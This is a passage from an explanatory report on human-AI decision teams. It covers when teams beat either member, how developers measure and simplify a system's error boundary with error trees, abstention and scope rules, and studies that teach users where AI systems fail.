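A more demanding but uncommon result is complementarity, in which the team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about human oversight of AI, summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. On average, teams did worse than the better of their two members. Teams tended to beat both members when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. Experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

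Complementarity is also a different goal from high team performance as Bansal and colleagues define it. In their game, no team could be more accurate than a person who always pressed "compute", so Marvin helped players only by saving them effort. A known error boundary can therefore be valuable even if complementarity is impossible.

How much a person can improve on an AI's accuracy depends largely on whether the two fail on the same cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, study rules that combine two team members' answers using each member's confidence. According to their theory, no such rule can be more accurate than the better member alone if the correlation between the members' errors is above a certain threshold. They tested this on 4,000 pairings of people and image classifiers. Combining the answers raised accuracy by 4.2 points in the pairs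 below the threshold and by a statistically insignificant 0.3 points in the others.

Developers can't rely on the paper's simple formula to decide whether a particular team can succeed. It sets the correlation threshold roughly equal to the members' accuracy, which holds only when both members are equally accurate and close to guessing. Guo and colleagues apply it to members with 80% accuracy. They also say that nearly perfect members need a correlation close to zero, whereas the formula would allow one close to 1. Their impossibility result covers only methods that rely on answers and confidence, so it doesn't apply to someone who has also learned that a classifier fails on blurred photographs.

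Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show how much it is worth to know an AI's reliability. In their model, a forecaster knows how her predictions compare with an AI's but not exactly how reliable the AI is. If she knew, she could benefit from any information in its forecasts that hers lacked. Without this knowledge, she can still be sure of an improvement if the AI's forecasts have a minimum connection with the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with hers. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be better, or she has to be worse, in proportion to the correlation. Byun and Wilder found positive correlations when they compared people with language models on real forecasting and social science questions. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlations but did not consistently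 remove them.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show a limit on combining forecasts without knowing how they are related. They consider a team whose members give calibrated probabilities, so that things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into yes-or-no answers does worse than the team's worst member in some situations, unless it practically always follows the same member. The team can safely depart from that member only when another is completely certain.

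This exception helps explain why one-sided errors are much less harmful than two-sided ones. When errors are one-sided, a user who knows the rule can be certain that the system is right wherever the rule does not apply, which she can never be when errors are two-sided. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one member make most of the decisions and the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes. Teams can also avoid the theorem's limits by collecting data on which member does better in which cases.

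### Giving up a region on purpose

If people will handle certain cases themselves, a designer can stop trying to make the system good at them. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for systems that act without a person reviewing each action. In the paper's example, users of a flight-booking agent always book business trips themselves because the agent does not know their company's rules. The designer can then leave business trips out of the training data and make the agent better at booking holidays.

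They illustrate the gain with a grid of 16 equally likely situations. The person sees only the row and the machine sees only the column. Each situation has a best action, expressed as a number, and the loss is the squared difference between the action taken and the best one. In the third row the best action is always 40, so the person can handle that row perfectly. In the other rows, the best action depends mostly on the column.

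A machine designed for all four rows has an average loss of 202 when it works alone. When the person hands it every row except the third, the team's average loss is 54.5. If the designer ignores the third row, the machine's own loss rises to about 268, but the team's loss falls to 5.3. The person can also recognise the machine's error boundary, because she can see the row where it does badly.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that the difference between the best machine for a team and the best machine on its own can be arbitrarily large. But they assume that the person knows who does better in each row and that the designer knows the best action in every situation. Even then, probably no efficient method can find the best set of rows in general. A designer can instead retrain the machine repeatedly on the cases that people hand over. This often worked well in simulations, but it can settle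 on a machine that is not the best.

### Whose cases fall inside the boundary?

A simple error boundary based on features that people can easily see may single out a group of people. Suppose a classifier is right about all 800 of a hospital's younger patients and wrong about all 200 older ones, so age alone predicts its errors. Another classifier is right about 80% of the patients in each age group, and its errors have no pattern. Both are 80% accurate overall, but for older patients the first is 0% accurate and the second is 80% accurate. Developers who train for worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy for whichever group the system serves worst, would reject the first classifier.

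Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplicity and fairness conflict in a related setting, where simple prediction functions can turn a group's disadvantage into bias against it. Their result concerns how a model makes its predictions, and a complicated model can have a simple error boundary, so it does not prove that simple boundaries are unfair. But developers who look for short rules will often find ones based on features like age.

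One reply is that a recommendation affects patients only through the doctor's final decision. If doctors make all the decisions about older patients themselves and are right 95% of the time, these patients do better than if doctors accepted all of the second classifier's advice. If doctors were right about only 75% of older patients, the simple boundary would leave that group worse off. Doctors must also remember to override the first classifier, because an older patient gets the wrong decision whenever they forget. At 95% accuracy, they have to override it for at least 84% of older patients, or the group does worse than with scattered errors.

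A hospital that assigns a region to human decision makers should therefore route those cases to them automatically, give them enough time, and compare results between groups. Developers can also look for boundaries based on missing test results or poor image quality, which have less to do with who the patient is. These boundaries may still affect some groups more than others, so the hospital still needs to compare results. Scattered errors can also be unfair, and a disparity is harder to correct if nobody has noticed it than if it follows a known rule.

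### Exploiting known failures

People who want a system to fail can also learn a simple error boundary. A claimant who knows which kinds of claims a fraud detector misses can make his claim look like one of them. Accuracy measured beforehand does not show this risk, because it predicts later accuracy only if the mix of cases stays the same. Suppose a system fails on every case inside the boundary and on no others. If manipulation doubles the share of cases inside the boundary from 20% to 40%, the system's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%.

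Assigning these cases to people limits the damage here too. With the game's payoffs, if a user overrides the system on all of them, her earnings fall from 3.2 to 2.4 cents per case because she has more work to do, but she still accepts no wrong advice. A user who accepts everything goes from earning nothing to losing 4 cents per case. Keeping the rule secret from outsiders may delay an attacker, but if it is short enough for staff to learn from examples, a persistent attacker can work it out too. The operator can sometimes detect this from a sudden rise in the number of cases inside the boundary.

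## How can developers make a system's errors simpler and more regular?

Before developers can choose or train a model for its error boundary, they have to measure how simple and regular that boundary is. One tool for this is the decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. For example, if a classifier predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital, an error tree predicts whether the classifier will be right about that patient. *Detecting algorithmic bias in medical-AI models using trees* (2023) says that decision trees may not be the most sophisticated method for analysing failures, but that people can easily interpret the results.

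### Fitting an error tree

The developer runs the classifier on patients whose outcomes she knows and marks each prediction as right or wrong. A standard program then looks for the question that best separates the errors from the successes, splits the patients by their answers, and repeats the search within each group. The final groups are the leaves of the tree. The first question might be whether the patient is over 75 and the next whether he has kidney disease, and most of the errors might end up in the leaf where both answers are yes.

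Such a tree translates into the formulas that Bansal and colleagues use. Each question on the path to a leaf becomes a condition. "And" joins these conditions, and "or" joins the leaves if several contain mostly errors. The size of the tree therefore indicates parsimony, and the mix of errors and successes in its leaves indicates stochasticity. A leaf with 40 errors and no successes is deterministic, while a leaf with 20 of each is no better than a coin toss. The developer has to limit the size of the tree, because a tree with enough questions can give every error its own leaf.

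She must also choose the tree's features. A tree that uses only the features the doctor can see estimates how good a rule the doctor could learn. A second tree that uses all the features in the classifier's data can reveal patterns the doctor cannot see. If the second tree separates the errors much better, the problem is representation mismatch, and displaying one more feature may solve it.

In *Towards Accountable AI*, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) used error trees to predict when a photo-captioning program would fail. Crowd workers judged whether each of 1,000 captions would satisfy a visually impaired user, and approved 57.8%. A single tree based on the objects and activities in the photographs predicted these judgments correctly 59.7% of the time, barely better than always predicting approval. Using separate trees for groups of similar photographs, such as kitchens or baseball games,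 raised the accuracy to 75.6%.

Some of this gain comes from the grouping alone. The workers approved every caption in the vegetable group, so its tree could be right every time without finding any pattern. But in the snowboarding group, the tree predicted the workers' judgments correctly for about 95% of captions, while always predicting approval would have been correct for about 75%. The groups averaged only about 33 photographs, so these figures are rough. They still suggest that a short rule can describe a system's errors within each type of case even when no short rule describes its errors overall.

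Some of the patterns were useful only to developers. The program's object detector detected a cat in 20% of the photographs, although only 3.8% contained one, and these detections were among the best clues to whether a caption would be satisfactory. A user looking at a photograph without a cat cannot tell that the program has detected one.

Nushi and colleagues also warn that error trees are not unique. If two features are closely related, the program tends to use one and leave out the other. This can help when the tree uses a feature the doctor cannot see, such as blood sodium. The developer can remove sodium and check whether kidney disease works almost as well.

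Developers no longer have to build such trees from scratch. Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* describes a tool that displays each group's error rate, its share of all errors, and its number of cases. *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis* (Nushi, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts people's incomes. The model is wrong for 23.65% of people overall, but for 96.77% of married people with more than 12 years of education and a capital gain above 4,401. That rate alone does not make the rule useful, since it could come from 30 errors in a group of 31 people. The group's share of all errors and its number of cases show how much of the problem the rule covers.

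### Two models with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical models each make 100 errors in 1,000 cases. For each model, the developer fits an error tree of the same size and picks the region that best separates that model's errors. The last two rows use the payoffs from Bansal and colleagues' game.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the region | 110 | 200 |
| Errors in the region | 95 (86%) | 40 (20%) |
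| Errors elsewhere | 5 of 890 (0.6%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |
| User accepts everything | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| User overrides in the region | $34.60 | $20.00 |

Someone who knows model A's rule earns almost the $36 she would earn if she could recognise every error. Knowing model B's rule earns her nothing extra. Model B's errors are more than twice as common inside the region the rule describes as outside it, but the model is still right about 80% of the time there, and at that accuracy accepting and overriding pay the same.

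If the task has only two possible answers, the developer can do even better with model A by reversing its answers inside the region. This corrects 95 errors and introduces 15, so the model now makes 20 errors in total. A user who accepts every answer then earns $36 without learning any rule. Developers should try to repair a regular failure before asking people to work around it. They can't always do so, because a task may have many possible answers, or the rule may depend on information that the user has but the model lacks.

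### Checking the tree on new cases

A program that compares many groups of cases will find some with high error rates by chance. If a model fails at random on 10% of cases, a group of 20 cases has about a 4% chance of containing at least five errors. Among 200 such groups, about nine would have an error rate of 25% or more and would look like weaknesses of the model.

The developer should therefore fit the tree on one set of cases and measure the error rates inside and outside its regions on another. Nushi and colleagues used cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts, fitted the tree on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part.

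The tree's accuracy in predicting success or failure is a poor measure when the model's errors are rare. For either of the two models above, a tree that always predicts success is right 90% of the time. A better measure is what the user would earn by following the rule on the new cases, because it accounts for both the errors the rule misses and the correct answers it makes her override.

### Choosing models and features

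Developers can use error trees to follow Bansal and colleagues' advice to choose the least stochastic of several similarly accurate models. They fit a tree of the same size to each candidate and compare what users would earn. This requires little beyond computing time and additional cases with known answers. The best of fifty candidates is probably ahead partly by luck, so developers need a third set of cases to measure how good it is. If all the candidates fail on the same cases, choosing among them doesn't help.

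Bansal and colleagues also recommend removing features that neither the model nor the user needs. For other features, they suggest weighing how much each one improves the model against how much harder it makes the errors to learn. Their experiment varied the number of features that players could see, so it mainly supports removing unneeded features from the screen.

Removing a feature from a model can add errors without making them easier to spot. If 100 patients look identical to a doctor and 70 of them will return to hospital, a classifier that cannot distinguish them either will predict that they all return, and be wrong about 30. A classifier that also uses their blood sodium might be wrong about only 10. Removing sodium would make the classifier's answers easier to predict, but it would add 20 errors, and the doctor cannot tell which predictions are wrong with either classifier.

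### Penalising complexity during training

Developers can also change how they train the model. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, propose tree regularisation, which rewards a neural network for behaving like a small decision tree. A network normally learns by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a measure of its prediction errors. Tree regularisation adds a penalty to that measure, in three steps:

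1. Fit a decision tree that imitates the network's answers.
2. Count how many questions this tree asks about an average case.
3. Multiply that number by a strength that the developer chooses, and add the result to the measure of prediction errors.

Training the network requires knowing how a small change in its weights would affect the penalty, but fitting a tree does not reveal this. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller network to estimate the number of questions from the first network's weights.

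They tested the method on speech recordings and on data from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 patients with HIV. When the imitating tree used an average of 2 to 10 decision steps per sepsis patient, the AUROC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher than with standard penalties that produced equally small trees. Updating the second network nearly doubled the length of a training round, but they did this only once every 25 rounds, so training took about 4% longer on average. The main drawback is lower accuracy, because a strong enough penalty rules out answers that a small tree cannot imitate. On one of the HIV tasks, all the methods performed poorly when the trees were small.

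The trees gave the same answers as the networks in 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the task. A doctor who used a tree to predict a network's answers would therefore be wrong in 7% to 19% of cases. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) adapts the method for cases where one small tree imitates the network poorly. The adapted version encourages the network to behave like a small tree within each of several contexts that people can recognise and the developer defines in advance.

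Tree regularisation simplifies the decision boundary, but the error boundary may remain as complicated as before. A classifier that predicts "will not return" for every patient has the simplest possible decision boundary, and a tree needs no questions to imitate it. It is wrong about exactly the patients who return, so predicting its errors is as hard as the original task. A simple decision boundary produces a simple error boundary only in some cases, such as the earlier example with age cutoffs at 65 and 75.

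### Abstention

Another approach is abstention, in which the system declines to answer some cases and passes them to a person. If model A abstains on its region of 110 cases, its coverage (the share of cases it answers) falls to 89%, and its error rate on the remaining cases falls from 10% to 0.6%. From the first case on, the user earns the same $34.60 as someone who knows the rule, and she doesn't have to notice errors or remember to check each case. But she has to do 110 cases herself, including 15 the model would have got right.

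Developers rarely have such a clear region to work with. According to *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), systems often abstain when a simple measure of their confidence is too low. A stricter threshold usually lowers the error rate, but it also lowers coverage, the share of cases the system answers. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) summarises this trade-off as the highest coverage a system can reach without exceeding a set error rate. In one illustration with a limit of 20% errors, one system can answer 40% of cases and another only 20%. A less accurate system can score higher on this measure if its errors are easier to predict.

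Abstention works only as well as the system can predict its errors. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained simple programs to predict from an exam question alone whether a language model would answer it correctly. Most did little better than chance, and a few reached an AUROC of about 0.7. The usable share of questions fell sharply when the permitted error rate dropped from 20% to 10%, and the best combinations of program and language model at one error rate were not always the best at another. The programs were deliberately basic and the language models dated from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not show what is possible today.

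A model can also learn to abstain. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) trains a model on examples labelled "yes", "no" or "to be decided". With an ordinary threshold, the model learns only "yes" and "no", and the developer adds abstention afterwards. Learned abstention lets the people who label the examples define what counts as insufficient evidence. If they consistently choose "to be decided" when a kidney test is missing, the model may learn a rule that users also understand.

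The user can see when a system abstains, so she doesn't have to predict it to avoid the system's errors. But if she can predict it, she can order a missing test in advance or set aside time for the cases she will have to do herself. She may also notice when abstention stops working, for example if the system suddenly answers cases that lack a kidney test.

Abstention can be hard to predict even if the model is simple. For example, a classifier might add 4 points for a previous admission, 3 for being over 75 and 1 for living alone. It predicts a return to hospital at 6 points or more and no return at 2 or fewer, and abstains in between. This means it predicts a return if the patient has had a previous admission and is over 75, no return if neither is true, and abstains if exactly one is true. The abstention rule has the structure of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins's Type II problem, with a Boolean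 complexity of 4, while the rule for each prediction has a complexity of 2.

*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* addresses this kind of model, which abstains when the score falls between two thresholds. It explains each result using the fewest facts about a case that guarantee that result, whatever the other facts are. For one patient in this example, the explanation would be "over 75 and no previous admission", since living alone makes no difference. The user gets this explanation only after the system has abstained, but seeing a few such explanations might help her learn to predict when it will abstain again.

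Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, warn that abstention can also be unfair, because it may reduce errors only for majority groups and so widen the gap between groups. Their method abstains when the classifier is uncertain or when a prediction seems unfair. It bases the fairness checks on readable rules, so the person who takes over the case can see what was wrong.

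### Limiting the system's scope

A developer can restrict a system with an explicit rule so that users know in advance which cases they must handle themselves. A hospital might bar its classifier from assessing patients over 75 with kidney disease because the error tree showed that it often fails on them. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a driving system that always detects pedestrians in daylight but often misses them at night. Because a human can take over after dark, this system is safer than one that performs better overall but fails unpredictably.

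Such a rule can be less efficient than a good confidence threshold because it excludes every case in the region, including those the system would get right. It also requires the relevant features to be known before the system runs. If they are in the patient's record, the software can enforce the rule, so nobody has to remember it. The developer can combine the two methods, using a rule to exclude the worst region and a threshold for the remaining cases. For model B, a rule would achieve little because it would exclude 200 cases and still leave an error rate of 7.5% on the others.

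If the developer knows which cases people will handle, she can also train the system for the rest, as in the flight-booking example from Greenwood and colleagues. Greenwood and colleagues recommend leaving people the categories in which the best action hardly varies, and giving the machine those in which the information it sees is a good guide to the best action. The best division becomes rapidly harder to find as the number of visible features grows. Three yes-or-no features create 8 categories, which can be divided between the person and the machine in 256 ways, while ten features create 1,024 categories and 2^1024 possible divisions. Greenwood and colleagues found an efficient method that works when either the person or the machine sees only a few features.

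### Training for the error boundary itself

In 2019, Bansal and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to develop algorithms that ensure parsimonious and non-stochastic error boundaries. They suggested including these properties in the training objective, and cited tree regularisation as a similar technique. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no method that directly optimises an error boundary for both properties.

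Greenwood and colleagues come closest, because they design the machine around categories that people can recognise. But they minimise the team's losses without limiting the length of the rule, so the best division may be a long list of unrelated categories. The team-utility training from 2020 also optimises the result of people's decisions rather than the shape of the boundary. Other researchers look for patterns in existing models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) mentions a method that extracts readable rules from a trained error predictor to identify where a model's performance is predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described the field as "vastly under-explored", and Pacchiardi and colleagues list training more predictable language models as a direction for future research.

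Developers could adapt tree regularisation so that the tree predicts the model's errors instead of its answers, but penalising only the size of this tree could make the errors less regular. If the errors follow no pattern, the best small tree has no splits and predicts that the model is always right. The penalty would then be zero for a model with completely scattered errors.

The penalty would also have to count the errors that the rule misses. With the game's payoffs, a user loses 4 cents for every case the rule covers, compared with accepting a correct answer, and 20 cents for every error outside it. Training could therefore minimise

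4 × (cases covered) + 20 × (errors missed) + *k* × (conditions in the rule),

where *k* is the value that the developer places on a shorter rule. Without the last term, this comes to 540 cents for model A and 2,000 for model B, which are the amounts by which their users fall short of $40, the most anyone could earn with a perfect model.

Minimising this would be difficult because each change to the model can change which rule is best. A developer could alternate between finding the best rule for the current model and retraining the model on the cases outside that rule. Like the repeated retraining that Greenwood and colleagues simulated, this process can stop before it reaches the best solution. The developer might end up with the first rule they found, even if users could have recognised a different region more easily.

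## Can users be told or taught where a system fails?

A developer can tell users about a system's errors instead of making those errors simpler. In the StarCraft II experiment, for example, explanations improved players' understanding of the AI helper.

The usual method has four steps:

1. Find groups of cases on which the system often fails.
2. Describe each group in words.
3. Teach users the descriptions.
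4. Test whether users now rely on the system more wisely.

An error tree can find and describe the groups of cases where a system fails if the cases have named features, such as age and diagnosis. Photographs and exam questions usually don't, so developers need another method for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated both steps and then taught people the results. The lessons helped people spot traffic lights with an image classifier, but didn't help them answer exam questions with a language model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examined the steps separately to find out why the lessons hadn't helped with exam questions. The language model's errors might have had no pattern, the descriptions might have been poor, or the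 final test might not have measured what people had learned.

### Which failures are worth teaching?

Stringham and colleagues judge a group of cases by its coverage and its error ratio. Coverage is the share of the system's errors that fall in the group, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. In the earlier comparison of two models with 100 errors each, model A's region has a coverage of 95% and an error ratio of 95/15, or about 6.3. Model B's region has a coverage of 40% and an error ratio of 40/160, or 0.25. One-sided errors have a coverage of 100%, and for a deterministic boundary the error ratio is also infinite, because the group contains no right answers.

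The payoffs in Bansal and colleagues' game determine how high the error ratio has to be. A user who overrides the system on a whole group saves 16 cents for every wrong answer and gives up 4 cents for every right one, so overriding pays if the error ratio is above 4/16 = 0.25. If she could recognise every error, she would save 16 cents on each. By learning a single group with coverage *k* and error ratio *e*, she gets this share of the full saving:

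*k* × (1 − 0.25/*e*)

The share is 91% for model A and zero for model B.

Stringham and colleagues took 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill each one tests, and looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that the model gets at least one problem in three wrong. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later and stronger model, had only one, which contained 11.2%. By the formula, a GPT-4o user who learned to avoid that group would get between 5.6% and 11.2% of the benefit of recognising every error.

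The errors therefore had patterns, but teaching users these patterns would have helped much less with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5. A stronger model's remaining errors may be spread over more kinds of problem, although a comparison of two old models is weak evidence for this. Stringham and colleagues also excluded one skill as an outlier because accuracy on it was 0%, though users would particularly want to know about such a skill.

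### Describing a group in words

Mozannar and colleagues convert each photograph or question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for cases with similar content, so that they can find groups of them. Their program then searches for regions where people would do better by changing how they use the AI. It compares the AI's answers with people's, so the lesson for a region can be either "use the AI" or "ignore it". These regions are not quite the same as the error boundary. If an AI gets 60% of very blurred photographs right and people get 50% right, people should use it there even though it often fails.

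A language model then writes a first description of each region from 15 examples inside it and 5 outside. The program finds the outside case that fits this description best and the inside case that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and asks for a new description. In one test, the region contained photographs of empty highways at night. The first description left out that the roads were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After two rounds of counterexamples, the description included "uncongested".

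Stringham and colleagues tested Mozannar and colleagues' method on groups whose correct descriptions they already knew. Another language model rated how well the generated descriptions matched the correct ones, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The method never averaged more than 3.25. A much simpler method did better in five of seven comparisons. It gave GPT-4o all the questions the model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. On university and school mathematics questions, the simpler method scored 4.47 and the older one 2.40. For abstract algebra, the older method produced a description of "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which could apply to most of mathematics.

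However, these ratings measure only whether a method found the known groups, and false descriptions did not lower the score. The simpler method is especially likely to produce false descriptions because it uses only the questions the model got wrong. If a developer used it on a classifier for heart patients, it might report that the classifier fails on people with heart disease, even though the patients it classifies correctly have heart disease too.

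### Lessons before the work begins

In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, participants had to describe the regions themselves. Only half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better afterwards. This was a reason to give people finished descriptions, though it doesn't prove that the descriptions helped, since attentive people may be good at both tasks.

In the 2023 experiments, each lesson began with an example from a region. The participant answered it with the AI's help and learned whether she and the AI had been right. She then saw a description of the region, advice to use or ignore the AI there, her own accuracy and the AI's, and more examples. At the end, she repeated the lessons she had got wrong.

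In one task, participants said whether a blurred photograph taken from a car contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, with answers and short explanations from GPT-3.5. Each traffic-light condition had 50 participants, who each judged 20 photographs. The table gives average accuracy.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
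|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With AI, advice shown on each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With AI, lessons and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With AI, simpler lessons | 80.4% | – |

On the traffic-light task, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points (*p* = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People also decided faster, in 5.9 seconds instead of 7.8. No other condition differed significantly from working with the AI without lessons.

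The experiment shows that the complete lessons helped, but not whether the descriptions or another part of them caused the improvement. The simpler lessons had no descriptions and used regions found by another method, yet people who took them were only 2.2 points less accurate than people who took the complete lessons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had no lessons but saw advice on each photograph came even closer.

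On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons: GPT-3.5 knew far more than the participants, and its explanations often stated that it couldn't answer. The knowledge gap matters because participants had to answer every question. Suppose the AI answers 40% of the questions on some subject correctly, while a participant who knows nothing about the subject would get 25% right by guessing among the four answers. She should follow the AI even if she knows that it usually fails there, so learning the error boundary wouldn't change her accuracy.

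### Descriptions shown with the case

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) displayed descriptions of an AI's behavior next to the cases they applied to, so participants didn't have to remember them. The study recruited 225 Mechanical Turk workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, 25 people worked without AI, 25 with a simulated AI, and 25 with the same AI and the descriptions.

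The AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only 40% of one group of five and 20% of another. In the review task, these groups were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two similar kinds of wren and two similar kinds of woodpecker. With each case in these groups, the people given descriptions saw a sentence stating how often the AI was wrong about that kind of case.

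People with descriptions were significantly more accurate than people without AI on reviews and birds. They did no better on satellite images, where people without AI were already right about 90% of the time. They were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who had the AI but no descriptions. The descriptions helped most clearly with woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers identified woodpeckers less accurately than people without AI, but people who also had descriptions did not.

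People may make little use of a correct description, as the fake review task shows. The task had two possible answers, so someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a description appeared would have judged 26 of the 30 reviews correctly, or 87%. Accepting every answer would have given 73%, and the average participant scored below that in all three conditions. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. They recommend that descriptions include a suggested action as well as a warning that the AI often fails.

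They also report that people with descriptions relied more on the AI where no description appeared. This would be sensible, because a missing warning is also information. But the evidence is thin, since the two groups with AI did not differ significantly on these cases. The descriptions did not change how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

### Predicting failures without answering the question

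Stringham and colleagues propose a different test for lessons. A participant sees a question and says whether she would use the AI for it, without answering it herself. This measures error predictability, her ability to anticipate when the AI is likely to fail, even if she knows nothing about the subject.

They tried this with 20 people, using exam questions and descriptions from Mozannar and colleagues' experiment. Each participant judged whether to use the AI on 20 questions, took the lessons, and judged the same questions again. Participants could also answer "uncertain", which was correct if none of the descriptions applied. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 scored higher, and the average improvement was large, at 0.88 standard deviations (*p* = 0.0009).

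Stringham and colleagues conclude that teaching can work for language models if researchers measure it properly. But their study had no control group that judged the questions twice without lessons. It also scored participants against the lessons instead of GPT-3.5's actual answers, so someone who applied a false rule would have scored well. The study therefore mainly shows that people can apply a rule they have just learned, and can't show whether better descriptions would have helped in the original experiment.

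The "uncertain" questions make the result even harder to interpret. The study added five questions because no description applied to them. Before the lessons, participants had no descriptions to compare these questions with, and nobody judged them correctly. Afterwards, 63% of the judgments were correct. If each participant saw five such questions among the 20, this change alone would raise the average score by about 16 points. The total gain was 11 points for participants with graduate training in computer science and 20 points for the others. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning when to answer "uncertain".

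The results also varied widely by subject. Accuracy rose in nine subjects, fell in four, and did not change in one. It rose from 13% to 87% on "global facts" and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. It also rose on the questions without a matching description.

The descriptions did not mention any of the four subjects in which people got worse. Participants had learned that the AI was good at sociology, and seem to have applied this to moral scenarios, where they should have expected it to fail. They had also learned that it was bad at quantitative calculations, and seem to have extended this to machine learning and statistics. People can therefore over-generalise a rule they have been taught, as the players in Bansal and colleagues' game did with rules they discovered themselves. Giving people a few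 examples of questions that a description does not apply to might help.

The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. Stringham and colleagues had first tried crowd workers, but even after they rewrote the instructions, only two of the six workers in a pilot seemed to understand the task. Ordinary users might find the lessons harder to apply.

### Confidence scores

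If a system displays its confidence in each answer, users may not need to be taught where it fails. How well this works depends on two properties of the confidence scores.

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy. Metacognitive sensitivity is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A classifier that is right for 80% of patients and displays "80%" for all of them is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity, and its user earns nothing on average under the game's payoffs. Another classifier, also 80% accurate overall, might display 95% for three quarters of patients and 35% for the rest, and be right at those rates. A user who accepts only its answers with 95% confidence earns an average of 2.25 cents per patient.

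If the second classifier displayed 70% and 60% instead, it would separate the patients just as well, but it would no longer be calibrated. A user who trusted the numbers would override every answer, since accepting an answer is the better choice only above 80%. Developers can often correct calibration afterwards by adjusting the numbers, but improving sensitivity without changing the model is harder, as Li and Steyvers explain in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025).

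In their experiment with moving dots, people did better with a less accurate assistant whose confidence marked its errors well. This paper works out when that should happen. In the simplest version, a person is right with probability *h* on every case, and the AI is right with probability *q*. Its sensitivity *d* is the distance between its average confidence on right and wrong answers, in standard deviations, with confidence expressed as log-odds. If the team uses the AI's answer only when its confidence makes it more likely to be right than the person, the team's accuracy is

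*h*[*q*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *q*)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *q*[1 − Φ(*r*)],

where *r* = (logit *h* − logit *q*)/*d* − *d*/2, logit *x* = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first part covers cases that go to the person, and the second covers the AI's right answers that the team accepts.

The table applies the formula to two hypothetical AIs. Sensitivity is on the same scale as in the dots experiment, from 0.5 (none) to 1 (perfect).

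| Person's accuracy | Team with AI 1 (75% accurate, sensitivity 0.6) | Team with AI 2 (65% accurate, sensitivity 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76% | 82% |
| 40% | 75% | 71% |

The less accurate AI is better for the more competent person, who can respond usefully when it signals uncertainty, while the less competent person does better with the more accurate AI.

Li and Steyvers tested a fuller version of the formula on 4,000 pairings of people and image classifiers. Its predictions correlated at 0.92 with the accuracy of the combined answers. But a program combined the answers, using each side's accuracy at each level of confidence, while real users have to decide for themselves when to defer.

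In a preregistered experiment, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025), in *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, found that showing people the AI's uncertainty improved neither team performance nor their mental models, compared with showing only its recommendations. When people also received guidance on what humans and the AI were each good at, they were significantly better at relying on themselves when they should, and team performance improved to some extent. Showing uncertainty alone may not be enough because a doctor who sees a low confidence score learns that the classifier may be wrong, but not whether she would do better herself. Participants in the experiment with dots learned the right answer after every case, which may have helped them judge this.

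Developers can also highlight individual words to which a language model gave a low probability, as Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting* describes. But a highlighted word may just be one of several good ways to phrase a true statement, and a false statement may contain no highlighted words. Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises developers to test them with their actual users.

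### Does teaching replace a short rule?

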